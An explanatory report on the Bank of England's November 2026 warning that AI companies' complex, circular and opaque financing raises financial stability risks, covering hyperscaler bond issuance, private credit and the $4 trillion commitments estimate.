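# The Bank of England's November 2026 warning on AI financing

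## The report, the committee behind it and what it concluded

The Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, sets interest rates and oversees the stability of the financial system. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), a group of officials and outside experts, does much of the stability work by looking for risks to the system as a whole and acting to reduce them. The FPC publishes its assessment twice a year in a Financial Stability Report (FSR). In the edition of 26 November 2026, it warned that companies are raising money for artificial intelligence (AI) so fast, and through such complex arrangements, that stress in one financial market has become more likely to spread to others.

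The Committee had agreed its view a week earlier, on 19 November. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on the same day as the Report, gives the judgement and the reasons for it. The Committee calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is complex because borrowers increasingly use layered structures in place of plain bonds and loans. It is circular because some AI companies finance others in the sector under arrangements tied to future revenue, so a supplier may be funding its own customer. It is opaque because outsiders then struggle to tell where risk is concentrated and who would bear a loss.

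The reasoning begins with the number of markets where AI companies now raise money. They sell shares, issue public bonds, borrow from private investment funds and use structures that combine these. Disappointing AI earnings would therefore hit several groups of investors at once, and those who lose heavily on AI shares may have to sell unrelated assets, such as government bonds, to raise cash. Debt adds to the danger because a lender whose borrower stops paying may be unable to pay its own creditors.

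The FPC considered this alongside higher interest rates and costs, which are weakening the finances of some households and adding to the strain on public debt. It judged that these conditions together raise the risk of several weak points failing at the same time. It described how damage would spread if something went wrong, but did not predict that AI investment would fail or estimate the probability of a crash.

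The hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet that build and run very large data centres, are on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank estimates that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones account of the Report. Off-balance-sheet commitments are promises of future payment that do not appear as debt in a company's main accounts.

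The November judgement also covers AI as a technology that banks use and criminals exploit. The FPC noted that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, had grown more sophisticated since July, and so had AI models that anyone can download and alter. It concluded that cyber attacks and operational failures had become a more prominent threat to financial stability, partly because many firms depend on the same suppliers.

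### The Committee and its powers

The FPC was created in response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which the government had to rescue several banks. Before then, supervisors had checked banks individually, and nobody had clear responsibility for the banking system as a whole. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page dates the committee's creation to 2011 and its place in the new regulatory system to 2013. Its first duty is to protect the stability of the UK financial system, and its second is to support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment. The Chancellor writes to it at least once a year with recommendations on both.

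The Committee normally has thirteen members. Six work for the Bank and are the Governor, his four deputies and the executive director for financial stability strategy and risk. Five come from outside and are chosen for their experience of finance. The other two are the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms and markets, and a Treasury representative, who cannot vote. Eleven of the twelve voting members attended on 19 November, including the Governor, Andrew Bailey. The twelfth, Clare Lombardelli, gave Bailey her views beforehand.

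The Committee acts mainly through other regulators. It can give a Direction, which is a binding instruction, to the FCA or to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. One Direction now in force concerns the leverage ratio, the minimum capital a bank must hold against its total assets, however safe they look. The FPC can also make Recommendations. If it makes one to the PRA or the FCA on a "comply or explain" basis, the regulator must carry it out or say publicly why it will not. Under a Recommendation of June 2025, the two regulators aim to limit mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of new mortgage lending.

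The FPC can also make Recommendations to other bodies, but with less certain results. In March 2023 it recommended that the Pensions Regulator should have a remit to take financial stability into account. In November 2026 the Bank of England still listed that Recommendation as outstanding.

The FPC adjusts the countercyclical capital buffer more regularly than any of its other tools. A bank's capital is the money that shareholders have put in or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors suffer any. The buffer is extra capital on top of the minimum. At the present rate of 2%, a bank needs £2 more capital for every £100 of UK lending, adjusted for the risk of each loan. When a shock comes, the Committee can cut the rate so that banks can take losses and keep lending. It did so after the Brexit referendum and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

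The FPC's powers do not extend to American technology companies. It cannot limit what Microsoft borrows, make a data-centre developer publish its contracts or set terms for a bond sold in New York. The capital buffer rate it sets applies only to UK lending. For loans abroad, the foreign authority sets the rate, and UK banks apply it up to a ceiling of 2.5%. The policy decisions in force at the November meeting covered pensions regulation, mortgages, the capital buffer and the leverage ratio, and no Direction or Recommendation dealt with borrowing by AI companies. On that subject, the Committee's influence comes from publishing what it sees, pressing investors to understand what they hold, and making sure that UK banks could absorb a loss that began elsewhere, which is why the warning about American technology debt appears beside several pages on the capital of British banks.

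### Bonds, spreads, private credit and leverage

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A company or government sells it to investors, pays interest for a fixed number of years and then repays the sum. Investors can sell the bond to one another in the meantime, so its price moves. If the price falls, a new buyer gets a higher return, called the yield, from the same interest payments. Rising yields therefore mean that bond prices have fallen and that new borrowing costs more. British government bonds are called gilts.

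Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to fail to pay. They give investment-grade ratings to bonds they consider unlikely to default, and many pension funds and insurers prefer these bonds or are allowed to buy little else. The CCC grade, much lower on the scale, is for borrowers in serious danger of default. Hyperscalers borrow mostly at the top of the scale, while some smaller companies in the AI business borrow at lower ratings.

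A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a safe government bond. If a government pays 4% and a company pays 5.5% to borrow for the same number of years, the spread is 1.5 percentage points, or 150 basis points. Narrow spreads mean that lenders demand little extra interest for taking risk. In December 2025 the FPC described spreads as narrow by historical standards. By November 2026 they had widened sharply for American CCC-rated debt and for some lower-quality AI borrowers, but had changed less for higher-rated companies. Lenders had begun to distinguish weak borrowers from strong ones, but had not withdrawn from the market as a whole.

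Private credit consists of loans that investment funds make directly to companies, without a bank or the public bond market. These loans are seldom traded, so they have no daily market price. Private markets as a whole, which include private equity as well as private credit, grew from about $3 trillion in 2008 to roughly $18 trillion in 2025, according to industry estimates that the FPC cited in March 2026. They have not been through a broad recession at that size. Private funds lend to AI projects, and they have also lent to software companies whose business AI may undercut. Worries about those software loans contributed to a rise in withdrawal requests early in 2026, and some funds that sell to individual savers limited withdrawals.

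Leverage is the use of borrowed money to buy more assets than one could with one's own money alone. Suppose a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy and professional investors, has $20 million of its own and borrows $80 million to buy $100 million of shares. If the shares fall 10%, the fund loses $10 million, half of its own money. Its lenders may then ask for money back, and the fund sells shares to repay them, which pushes the price down further. The FPC calls this selling deleveraging. It observed an example in November 2026, when AI-related shares fell sharply after the American midterm elections and sales by some hedge funds deepened the fall.

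### How the warning grew

The FPC's concern began with share prices. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), the committee judged that equity valuations looked stretched on a number of measures and that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased.

Two months later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published on 2 December, connected those prices to debt. American share valuations were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, and the FPC singled out technology companies focused on AI. The report cited an estimate, which it attributed to the industry, that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over the following five years. The hyperscalers would pay for much of this from their own cash, but about half would come from outside, mostly as debt. If the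 estimate is right, that means more than $2.5 trillion of outside financing.

At that stage the worry was that if share prices fell, losses on lending could make matters worse. Bailey was fairly relaxed about the comparison with the dot-com years. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* quoted him as saying, "These companies have got positive cash flows, they are not created on hope," although he added that not every company would win. The distinction is real, since many internet firms of the 1990s had almost no income, but it is less reassuring about spending that a company's own cash does not cover.

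The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that investors had started to share the doubt. Early in the year they had sold hyperscalers' shares because they were concerned about how much debt the companies would need and whether the returns would arrive. The FPC then had a further reason to question AI valuations after war broke out in the Middle East, because making chips and running data centres both take a lot of energy. The price of Brent crude oil had at one point been more than 60% above its pre-war level. The Committee was less worried about the use of AI inside finance. It found little evidence that banks and insurers were letting advanced AI make core decisions, such as whom to lend to or what to trade, but it expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly.

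The FPC's tone on borrowing changed in July, when it wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI companies' use of credit markets had "accelerated rapidly" and that the pace of investment had no historical precedent. Two of the Report's six main sections, thirty pages in all, dealt with AI. One covered its effects on markets and the economy, and the other covered the most advanced models and cyber risk. The Committee now treated the design of the debt as a concern in its own right, warning that growing complexity and opacity could increase the risks to financial stability. It also pointed to a substantial rise in hedge fund borrowing to buy shares. However, it saw little evidence that AI companies were crowding other businesses or governments out of the funding markets.

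Figures from the autumn support the evidence of acceleration. Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, reported the Bank's count of about $450 billion of AI-related debt issued worldwide by early September, more than double the total for all of 2025. If the externally financed half of the $5 trillion estimate were spread evenly, it would come to roughly $500 billion a year in debt and new shares. Borrowers had raised nearly that much in debt alone in little more than eight months. Bailey told the BBC at the time that every AI company was "currently priced to be a winner". He cited Netscape, an early internet leader that no longer exists, and said that markets could see some correction.

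In November the FPC judged that the growth and spread of AI financing was already tying markets more closely together, whereas before it had written only about what might follow a fall in prices. It also added the point about AI companies financing one another, which does not appear in the July summary, and modified its view on crowding out. The Committee now thought that AI investment increases the world's demand for capital and that this "may be contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates", meaning interest rates after inflation. If so, households and governments with no stake in AI are already paying slightly more to borrow because of the boom. But AI's contribution is uncertain, since energy prices and public borrowing were also pushing rates up during the same months.

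These figures measure different things. The $5 trillion is a forecast of spending, the $450 billion covers debt from every kind of AI-related borrower, and the $305 billion counts only the hyperscalers' bonds. All three point to growth, and the Committee's concern also grew over the year. In December 2025 it saw debt as something that could worsen a fall in share prices. By November 2026 the way the money was being borrowed had become a danger that the Committee would have had reason to describe even if share prices had been modest.

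### The economy in November 2026, and the findings on the other side

Fighting between the United States and Israel on one side and Iran on the other began in late February 2026 and nearly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil and gas. An agreement between Washington and Tehran in June brought energy prices most of the way back down. By November, when the Bank issued its warning, energy prices had risen again, along with inflation and the interest rates that markets expected central banks to set.

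Government bond yields stood near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. The rise mainly reflected expected interest rates in Britain, while doubts about public finances and politics played a larger role in France. Public debt worldwide has kept growing faster than national income, which leaves governments less able to respond to the next shock with more spending. The same conditions make borrowing more expensive for AI companies just as they need to borrow more.

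The pressure extends to British mortgages. In December 2025, according to the BBC, the Bank expected 3.9 million borrowers to move to higher rates by 2028. In March the FPC estimated that about 5.2 million could face higher payments by the end of 2028. 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Hong Kong press account of the November Report, puts the figure at about 6.5 million households over the next three years, with a median increase of £100 a month. The periods differ slightly, but not enough to explain the rise. Households with higher payments would have less to spare if a fall in markets caused a recession.

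However, the Committee also found that investment in AI had supported global growth and helped the world economy withstand the energy shock. The financial system had also come through several periods of market stress. AI shares fell sharply after the midterm elections, South Korean shares swung violently, and French government bonds sold off. Leveraged funds amplified the moves in all three cases, but each time the effects on other markets were limited and the gilt market worked normally.

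That record is the best evidence against the more alarming readings of the warning, but it comes from moderate shocks that did not all happen at once. The FPC expects that a more severe fall in shares could lead investors to sell in other markets, including government debt.

The Committee was more confident about British banks. They are well capitalised, few of their loans have gone bad, and their gross lending to UK households and businesses in the third quarter of 2026 was 9% higher than a year before. The Committee left the capital buffer at 2%. On the day of the warning, it also finished a long review of bank capital and backed lower requirements for the major UK banks.

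## How AI data centres are paid for

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for new data centres with the cash their businesses produced. By autumn 2026, Amazon and Alphabet, two of the largest, were spending more than that and making up the difference from savings, lenders and new shareholders.

Company accounts show the change through three figures. Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in after paying its staff, suppliers and taxes. Capital expenditure is its spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and machines. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. It is negative when the company has spent more than it took in.

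Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of $11.2 billion for 2025, down from $38.2 billion in 2024. Over the twelve months to September 2026 it was minus $42.4 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Amazon's operating cash flow was 45% higher than in 2024, but its capital spending had almost tripled. Alphabet's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter of 2026, when its capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026).

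| Company and period | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Spending as share of cash flow | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 | $115.9bn | $77.7bn | 67% | $38.2bn |
| Amazon, 2025 | $139.5bn | $128.3bn | 92% | $11.2bn |
| Amazon, 12 months to September 2026 | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | 125% | –$42.4bn |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | 121% | –$9.1bn |

(Amazon's capital spending here is the difference between its operating and free cash flow, which leaves out money it recovered from property sales and incentives. Alphabet's operating cash flow comes from the same subtraction in reverse.)

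Alphabet could report a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter it ran short of cash because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. If a company pays $50 billion upfront for machines that should last five years, its profit falls by only about $10 billion a year. Much of the cost of the current building boom will therefore reduce profits in later years.

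Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company's capital spending to reach $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Most of it is for AI data centres, though the total also covers robots and satellites. The other hyperscalers are also spending more. In July the Bank of England found that the combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was falling, with analysts forecasting further falls. Those analysts have also kept raising their forecasts of the five companies' capital expenditure for 2028, from less than $600 billion in December 2025 to more than $1 trillion by the following summer.

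The companies have chosen to spend at this rate, arguing that customers are waiting. Sales at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, grew 39% in the year to the third quarter, and Jassy expects growth of about 40% in each of the next two years. Amazon has $578 billion of orders yet to fulfil, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of its call with investors. Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Investors still sold both companies' shares after the results. Lenders regard such companies as safe in large part because they can usually restore their free cash flow by building less, but they have less room to do so once they have signed long leases and purchase contracts.

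### Who loses first

If a company fails, lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a building, are repaid first from the sale of those assets. Lenders without such a claim come next, and shareholders get whatever is left, which is often nothing. Shareholders therefore take the first loss, and in return they keep the profits if the business does well.

The risk to lenders also depends on who borrows. When Amazon borrows in its own name, it owes the money whether or not a particular data centre earns anything, and it can repay the debt with income from its shops or advertising. A data centre that earns less than expected would reduce Amazon's profit. When a developer sets up a separate company to own one data centre, lenders may have only that building and its tenant to rely on, so they could go unpaid if it earns less than expected.

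Paying for data centres from a company's own cash poses the least risk to the rest of the financial system. If the investment fails, the company's shareholders lose money, but no lender goes unpaid. In July, the Bank of England cited estimates by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that data centres will need a great deal of outside funding between 2026 and 2028, more than half of which could be debt.

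### Investment-grade bonds

Most of the hyperscalers' own borrowing is in investment-grade bonds, bought mainly by insurers, pension funds and bond funds. The bonds rank equally with the issuing company's other unsecured debts and are not secured on any particular building. Most hyperscalers have little debt for their size and credit ratings of AA- or better, close to the top of the scale. In July the Bank found that investors had absorbed the new bonds easily.

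According to the Bank of England, the hyperscalers' expected bond sales of more than $305 billion in 2026 are around 8% of global investment-grade issuance. Morningstar reported that these sales are more than double the 2025 amount, which puts the 2025 total below about $153 billion. The 8% share implies that companies worldwide issue roughly $3.8 trillion of investment-grade bonds a year, less than the US Treasury alone sells, though rounding in the 8% means the total could be anywhere from $3.6 trillion to $4.1 trillion.

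Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes (bonds) and $12.4 billion from shares in the third quarter, together more than four times the quarter's cash shortfall of $9.1 billion. It had a reason to raise money early, since Rijo calculated that it would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. If its operating cash flow stayed at the third-quarter level, that spending would leave a further gap of $21 billion to $31 billion.

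At the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers accounted for only 3% of outstanding investment-grade debt in US dollars, but by early May 2026 they had sold more than 15% of the year's new bonds in that market. This share is higher than the Bank's 8% partly because it covers only dollar bonds sold in the first months of the year. The companies also borrow in other currencies, and the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) examines their growing presence among issuers of euro bonds.

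The six biggest American banks typically issue $150 billion to $170 billion of senior debt a year, according to Barclays analysis cited by the Bank of England. The hyperscalers are on course to sell nearly twice as much. JP Morgan expected technology to overtake US banks by the end of 2026 as the largest sector in dollar investment-grade debt. Many bond funds copy the make-up of the market, so they will lend more to technology companies without anyone having judged that the companies merit it.

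Buyers are more likely to lose money through a fall in the price of the bonds. Debt for AI investment has tended to run for more than ten years because insurers and pension funds want long-term income. Long bonds lose more value when interest rates rise. If investors began to demand 6% on a 20-year bond that pays 5%, its price would fall by about 11%, compared with about 4% for a five-year bond. A fund that had to sell early would take that loss, while an insurer that held the bond to maturity would still receive everything it was owed.

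Long loans suit a data centre's buildings better than its chips. Up to mid-2026, most of the debt had paid for buildings and facilities, which should last for decades, although a building that cannot support the latest chips may lose its value much sooner. JP Morgan estimates that chips will need more than $2 trillion of funding over five years, but most bond investors prefer loans that last longer than the chips do. Nobody is sure how long the chips will remain useful. Shortages have kept older ones in demand, but rapid improvement could make them obsolete early. A hyperscaler that borrows in its own name carries this risk. In other arrangements, the contract determines how much of the risk falls on the lender or the tenant.

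### Lower-rated bonds and leveraged loans

Smaller data-centre operators and other companies with weaker finances cannot borrow on Amazon's terms. Some sell high-yield bonds, which are rated below investment grade. Others take out leveraged loans, which are made to companies that already have heavy debts. Banks usually arrange these loans and then sell most of them to investment funds. The interest normally moves with market rates, so the borrower's costs rise within months when rates go up. Leveraged lenders often have a claim on the company's assets, but high-yield bondholders frequently do not and would recover less if the company failed. Shareholders still lose first, but they have put in less money relative to the debt, so a smaller fall in the value of the business can cause losses for lenders and bondholders.

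AI companies accounted for 41% of new American high-yield bonds in the first half of 2026, excluding bonds that replaced old ones, according to the Bank of England. At the end of 2025 they made up only 1% of JP Morgan's index of high-yield debt, so most of the debt that high-yield investors already held came from other industries.

### Private credit

Private credit funds lend to data-centre projects with money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy individuals. The fund and the borrower negotiate the terms directly, and can schedule repayments around when a building opens or a tenant starts paying rent. Borrowers generally pay more than they would in the bond market, but they get flexibility and don't have to publish much. Many of the loans go to special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies that each own a single project.

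The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI investment accounted for 34% of private credit financing in 2025, up from 9% in 2024. If this is even roughly right, many funds now depend on the same industry. A project's owners would take the first losses, followed by investors in the fund that lent to it. A bank that had lent to the fund would lose money only after those investors had lost their stake.

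In July the Bank said that the risk of such debt depends mainly on the leases and guarantees behind it. A loan on a building that Microsoft has promised to rent for twenty years is about as risky as a loan to Microsoft. If the tenant can leave after five years, the lender takes the risk that no one else will want the building. Outsiders seldom see the contract, so they cannot tell which kind of loan a fund has made.

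### Selling shares

A company pays no interest on money it raises by selling new shares, and it does not have to repay that money. The buyers become part-owners and bear losses before lenders do, while existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026 and another $12.4 billion in the third. The total of about $97 billion was unusually large for a company making a large profit.

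The Bank of England considered that share sales could be good for financial stability. They spread the funding across more investors, leave a company room to borrow later, and create no debt to default on if the money is lost. SpaceX, which is partly an AI company, completed the largest stock market flotation in history earlier in 2026, and the Bank expected OpenAI and Anthropic to follow. It thought borrowing was likely to increase alongside share sales, because the companies' funding needs had grown so much.

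Share sales also leave ordinary savers more exposed to AI companies. These companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in June 2026, up from a quarter in 2022. Every large flotation adds to the AI shares that pension funds hold.

### Borrowing more than the British government

According to Morningstar, adding the bonds of chipmakers and data-centre operators to those of the hyperscalers would take the total above what the governments of some large advanced economies borrow, including the United Kingdom. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) describes the total as higher than the debt issuance of many states.

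The comparison could refer to gross or net issuance. Gross issuance is the value of all the bonds a borrower sells in a year. Net issuance is that amount minus the value of the old bonds it repays. If a government sells £250 billion of bonds and uses £150 billion of the money to repay old ones, its gross issuance is £250 billion and its net issuance is £100 billion. Neither Morningstar nor EconoTimes specifies which measure the Bank used.

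The figure is probably gross, because "issuance" without a qualifier usually means everything sold. The Bank's July comparison also supports this reading. It found that the hyperscalers' bond sales in the first half of the year were broadly comparable in scale with UK gilt issuance over the same period. Those five companies alone were already selling about as much debt as the British government, so it is unsurprising that the wider group has sold more.

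Comparing borrowing net of repayments would probably make the AI companies look even larger. Britain must constantly replace debt that falls due, while the hyperscalers had little debt until recently, so almost all the debt they sell requires new money from investors. Either way, the comparison covers one year's borrowing, not the total each side owes.

The November figures may not cover the same companies as the July figures. In July, the Bank counted five hyperscalers. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, names SpaceX as a sixth company in the group behind the Bank's estimate of total commitments. If the $305 billion also includes SpaceX, it is not strictly comparable with the July figures.

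The Bank expects the industry to need more money in 2027 and to seek it from all of these markets, including through public and private share sales. Company plans support that forecast. Amazon told investors that its capital spending would rise significantly from this year's $220 billion. If its operating cash flow does not rise by as much, its shortfall will grow.

### Why others may pay more to borrow

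Companies, governments and home buyers compete for the limited savings available worldwide at any time. When one group wants much more, it has to offer a higher return to attract money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Other borrowers then have to offer more as well, which raises real interest rates. The Bank said in July that the increase is larger if people do not respond by saving more.

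The hyperscalers add to this pressure on interest rates even when they do not borrow. A company that kept its spare cash in government bonds, or returned it to shareholders who reinvested it, was supplying savings to other borrowers. When it spends the cash on a data centre instead, that supply shrinks. The effect on interest rates therefore depends on total AI investment, and the $305 billion in bonds pays for only part of that.

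Most borrowers would face the extra cost gradually, as new loans replaced old ones. If real rates were 0.1 percentage points higher, a government would pay an extra £100 million a year on every £100 billion of debt it refinanced. Households would pay more when they renewed a fixed-rate mortgage, and businesses when they replaced a loan.

Crowding out is a related but narrower effect, in which investors have bought so many AI bonds that another company struggles to sell its own or has to pay a wider spread. The Bank found little sign of it in July, when investment-grade spreads were still narrow despite the large volume of new bonds. Real rates can still rise while spreads stay narrow, because a general increase raises yields on safe government bonds and company bonds by the same amount.

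The Committee says that AI's demand for savings may be affecting real rates, but the Bank of England record gives no estimate of the size of the effect. The record attributes the higher central bank rates that markets expect in Britain to energy prices and resilient economic growth. AI may also have contributed to those expectations, since the Committee credits AI investment with supporting global growth. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of AI's demand for savings from that of a stronger economy.

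Governments could also gain from the boom if AI makes workers more productive, because faster economic growth would raise tax revenue and make public debt easier to carry, even at higher interest rates. In July the Bank of England found that investors were expecting this. However, the boom has already increased demand for savings, while most of the productivity gain is still a forecast.

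## What the $4 trillion figure counts

The Bank's estimate of slightly more than $4 trillion combines what the hyperscalers already owe with payments they have promised to make later, some of them only if something goes wrong. According to EconoTimes, it covers issued debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. The estimate appears in the Report but not in the Committee's Record. By comparison, the $305 billion of bonds that the hyperscalers are selling in 2026 is one year's borrowing.

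Faisal names the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Like EconoTimes and Morningstar, he gives no date for the data and no breakdown of the total. The date could matter because these companies take on obligations quickly. For example, SpaceX struck a $32 billion debt deal to pay for access to chips about a week before the Report came out, and a total based on summer accounts would omit it.

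### What the companies have promised

Issued debt is the simplest part. It consists of bonds and loans, which the company must repay in full on fixed dates.

Hyperscalers sign many leases while the data centre is still under construction, and start paying rent when the landlord hands it over. Under American accounting rules, the tenant records a liability for the future rent on its balance sheet when the lease begins, which is also at handover. Until then, the commitment appears only in the notes to the accounts. According to a count by the rating agency Moody's, cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), the five largest American hyperscalers had committed $969 billion to data-centre leases by the end of 2025. About two-thirds of that, $662 billion, was for leases that had not begun.

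A purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy something later, such as chips, electricity or computing capacity in another company's data centre. The strictest form is a take-or-pay contract, in which the buyer must pay even if it no longer wants the goods. Buyers usually pay for chips around delivery, while electricity contracts can run for more than a decade. The money goes to suppliers, so the company has not borrowed anything, but a take-or-pay contract can be as hard to get out of as a debt.

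A hyperscaler that guarantees a developer's loan pays only if the developer defaults. It can also give a residual value guarantee, promising that a building will be worth at least a set amount on a set date. If the guaranteed value is $10 billion and the building turns out to be worth $6 billion, the hyperscaler pays the $4 billion difference, but it pays nothing if the building is worth $10 billion or more.

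A backstop is a promise to pay, buy or lend if someone else fails to, and a guarantee is one kind. A company can also agree to rent space that a developer cannot fill, or to lend to a project if its other funding falls through, which is probably what EconoTimes means by backup facilities. Nobody can predict when these payments will fall due, and many never will.

### What other counts suggest about the mix

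The US Federal Reserve published a similar count about two weeks before the Bank of England did. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that it covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, along with the chip designers Broadcom and Nvidia, but not SpaceX. The seven companies had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not begun, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said their debt should pass $800 billion before the end of 2026. Together, these amounts come to more than $3.8 trillion. If the Bank's total is made up similarly, issued debt is about a fifth of it.

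The Japanese newspaper Nikkei found a different mix in the accounts of five large technology companies, according to Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*. Their off-balance-sheet liabilities had grown eightfold in about four years to $1.65 trillion, mainly because of long-term commitments for data centres, chips and servers. Their reported debt was about $1.35 trillion.

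| Who counted | Companies | Debt | Other commitments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Six hyperscalers | No published split in press accounts | No published split in press accounts | Just over $4tn |
| Federal Reserve | Five hyperscalers, Broadcom and Nvidia | More than $0.8tn (expected by end of 2026) | More than $3tn | More than $3.8tn |
| Nikkei | Five technology companies | About $1.35tn | About $1.65tn | About $3tn |
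| Moody's | Five hyperscalers | Not counted | $0.97tn (data-centre leases only) | Not applicable |

The Fed's list is longer than Nikkei's, yet its figure for debt is much lower, so the two must define debt differently. Nikkei may have counted liabilities for leases already running as debt. The Fed's figure for other commitments is nearly twice Nikkei's, perhaps partly because it includes Nvidia, which according to Faisal has been backstopping other companies in the AI supply chain. In both counts, debt is less than half the total. The same is probably true of the Bank's $4 trillion, but the gap between the two counts is a reason not to estimate a precise share.

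### Why a dollar of rent is not a dollar of debt

The Fed cautioned that its off-balance-sheet figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. Suppose a company agrees to pay rent of $5 billion a year for 20 years. The undiscounted total is $100 billion. But the company can earn interest on money that is not yet due, so at a rate of 5% it would need only about $62 billion today to cover all 20 payments.

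By contrast, a company's accounts leave out future interest on its bonds. A company that sells $100 billion of 20-year bonds at 5% will pay $100 billion in interest over the 20 years and then repay the $100 billion it borrowed, but its accounts show a debt of only $100 billion. Undiscounted rent therefore looks large beside debt, even when the two cost the company about the same. Morningstar does not say whether the Bank discounted the future payments in its own estimate.

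Guarantees are even harder to add to the rest. Barr called the Fed's $3 trillion the "potential maximum nominal value" of the obligations, which means that the total includes each guarantee at the most the company could have to pay. Suppose a company guarantees $100 billion of loans, and there is a 5% chance that the lenders will call on the guarantee. If they do, the company will recover 60% of what it pays by selling the data centres. Its expected loss is therefore 5% of 40% of $100 billion, or $2 billion. A count of maximum values would still include $100 billion for the guarantee, the same amount as for $100 billion of debt, which the company would owe in full.

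The expected cost of $2 billion is a better guide to the likely loss than the guarantee's face value, but it doesn't show how bad the worst year could be. It averages a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing $40 billion. In the bad case, the company would also have to find $100 billion in cash before it could sell anything. Guarantees on different data centres are likely to fall due together, since weak demand for computing would hurt them all.

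### Counting the same building twice

A single data centre can add to the total more than once. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, describes a common arrangement in which a separate company borrows to build or buy the data centre. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake in that company and commits to leasing the data centre for a long term or buying its capacity, and may also give guarantees.

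Suppose the separate company borrows $10 billion. The hyperscaler guarantees the loan and also promises the company rent of $900 million a year for 20 years, or $18 billion in all. The two promises add up to $28 billion. But the hyperscaler would not normally have to pay both in full, because the separate company uses the rent to repay the loan, which reduces the amount guaranteed.

With a short lease, the overlap can disappear. If the hyperscaler has signed for only four years, it has promised $3.6 billion of rent. If it leaves then, it may also have to make a payment under a residual value guarantee. In this case, adding the two gives a fair measure of the most it could pay. An outsider would need to read the contract to know which case applies.

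Deals between the hyperscalers can also inflate the total. If Meta committed to buy $10 billion of computing from Oracle, and Oracle committed to pay $6 billion in rent for the building that would supply it, the group's commitments would rise by $16 billion, even though Oracle could pay the rent out of what it received from Meta. Borrowing to pay for chips already ordered has a similar effect. Until the chips arrive, both the debt and the order count towards the total, even if the borrowed money is still in the bank.

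The estimate, as the press accounts describe it, also leaves out what customers have promised to pay the hyperscalers. Amazon's $578 billion of unfilled orders would help fund its own commitments, provided the customers can pay.

EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports the Bank's explanation that long-term commitments give financing vehicles an expected income, which helps them borrow. This connection creates the overlap between a lease and a guarantee. Neither EconoTimes nor the Committee's Record explains whether the Bank removed such overlaps from the $4 trillion. If it did not, the figure overstates the maximum the companies could have to pay under the contracts it covers.

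### What the headlines blurred

The $4 trillion is a total of companies' obligations, and both EconoTimes and Faisal make clear that it is not a loss. The companies could meet every obligation without anyone losing money. Investors have not handed over this sum, although the summary of Faisal's article calls it "AI financing". For example, when a hyperscaler signs a lease on an unfinished building, no one has yet lent it anything.

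The $4 trillion figure leaves out much of what smaller data-centre operators such as CoreWeave have borrowed in their own names, and it may include debt unrelated to AI. EconoTimes describes the obligations as linked to AI infrastructure, but Morningstar refers to the hyperscalers' total debts, which would include anything Amazon borrowed to build warehouses.

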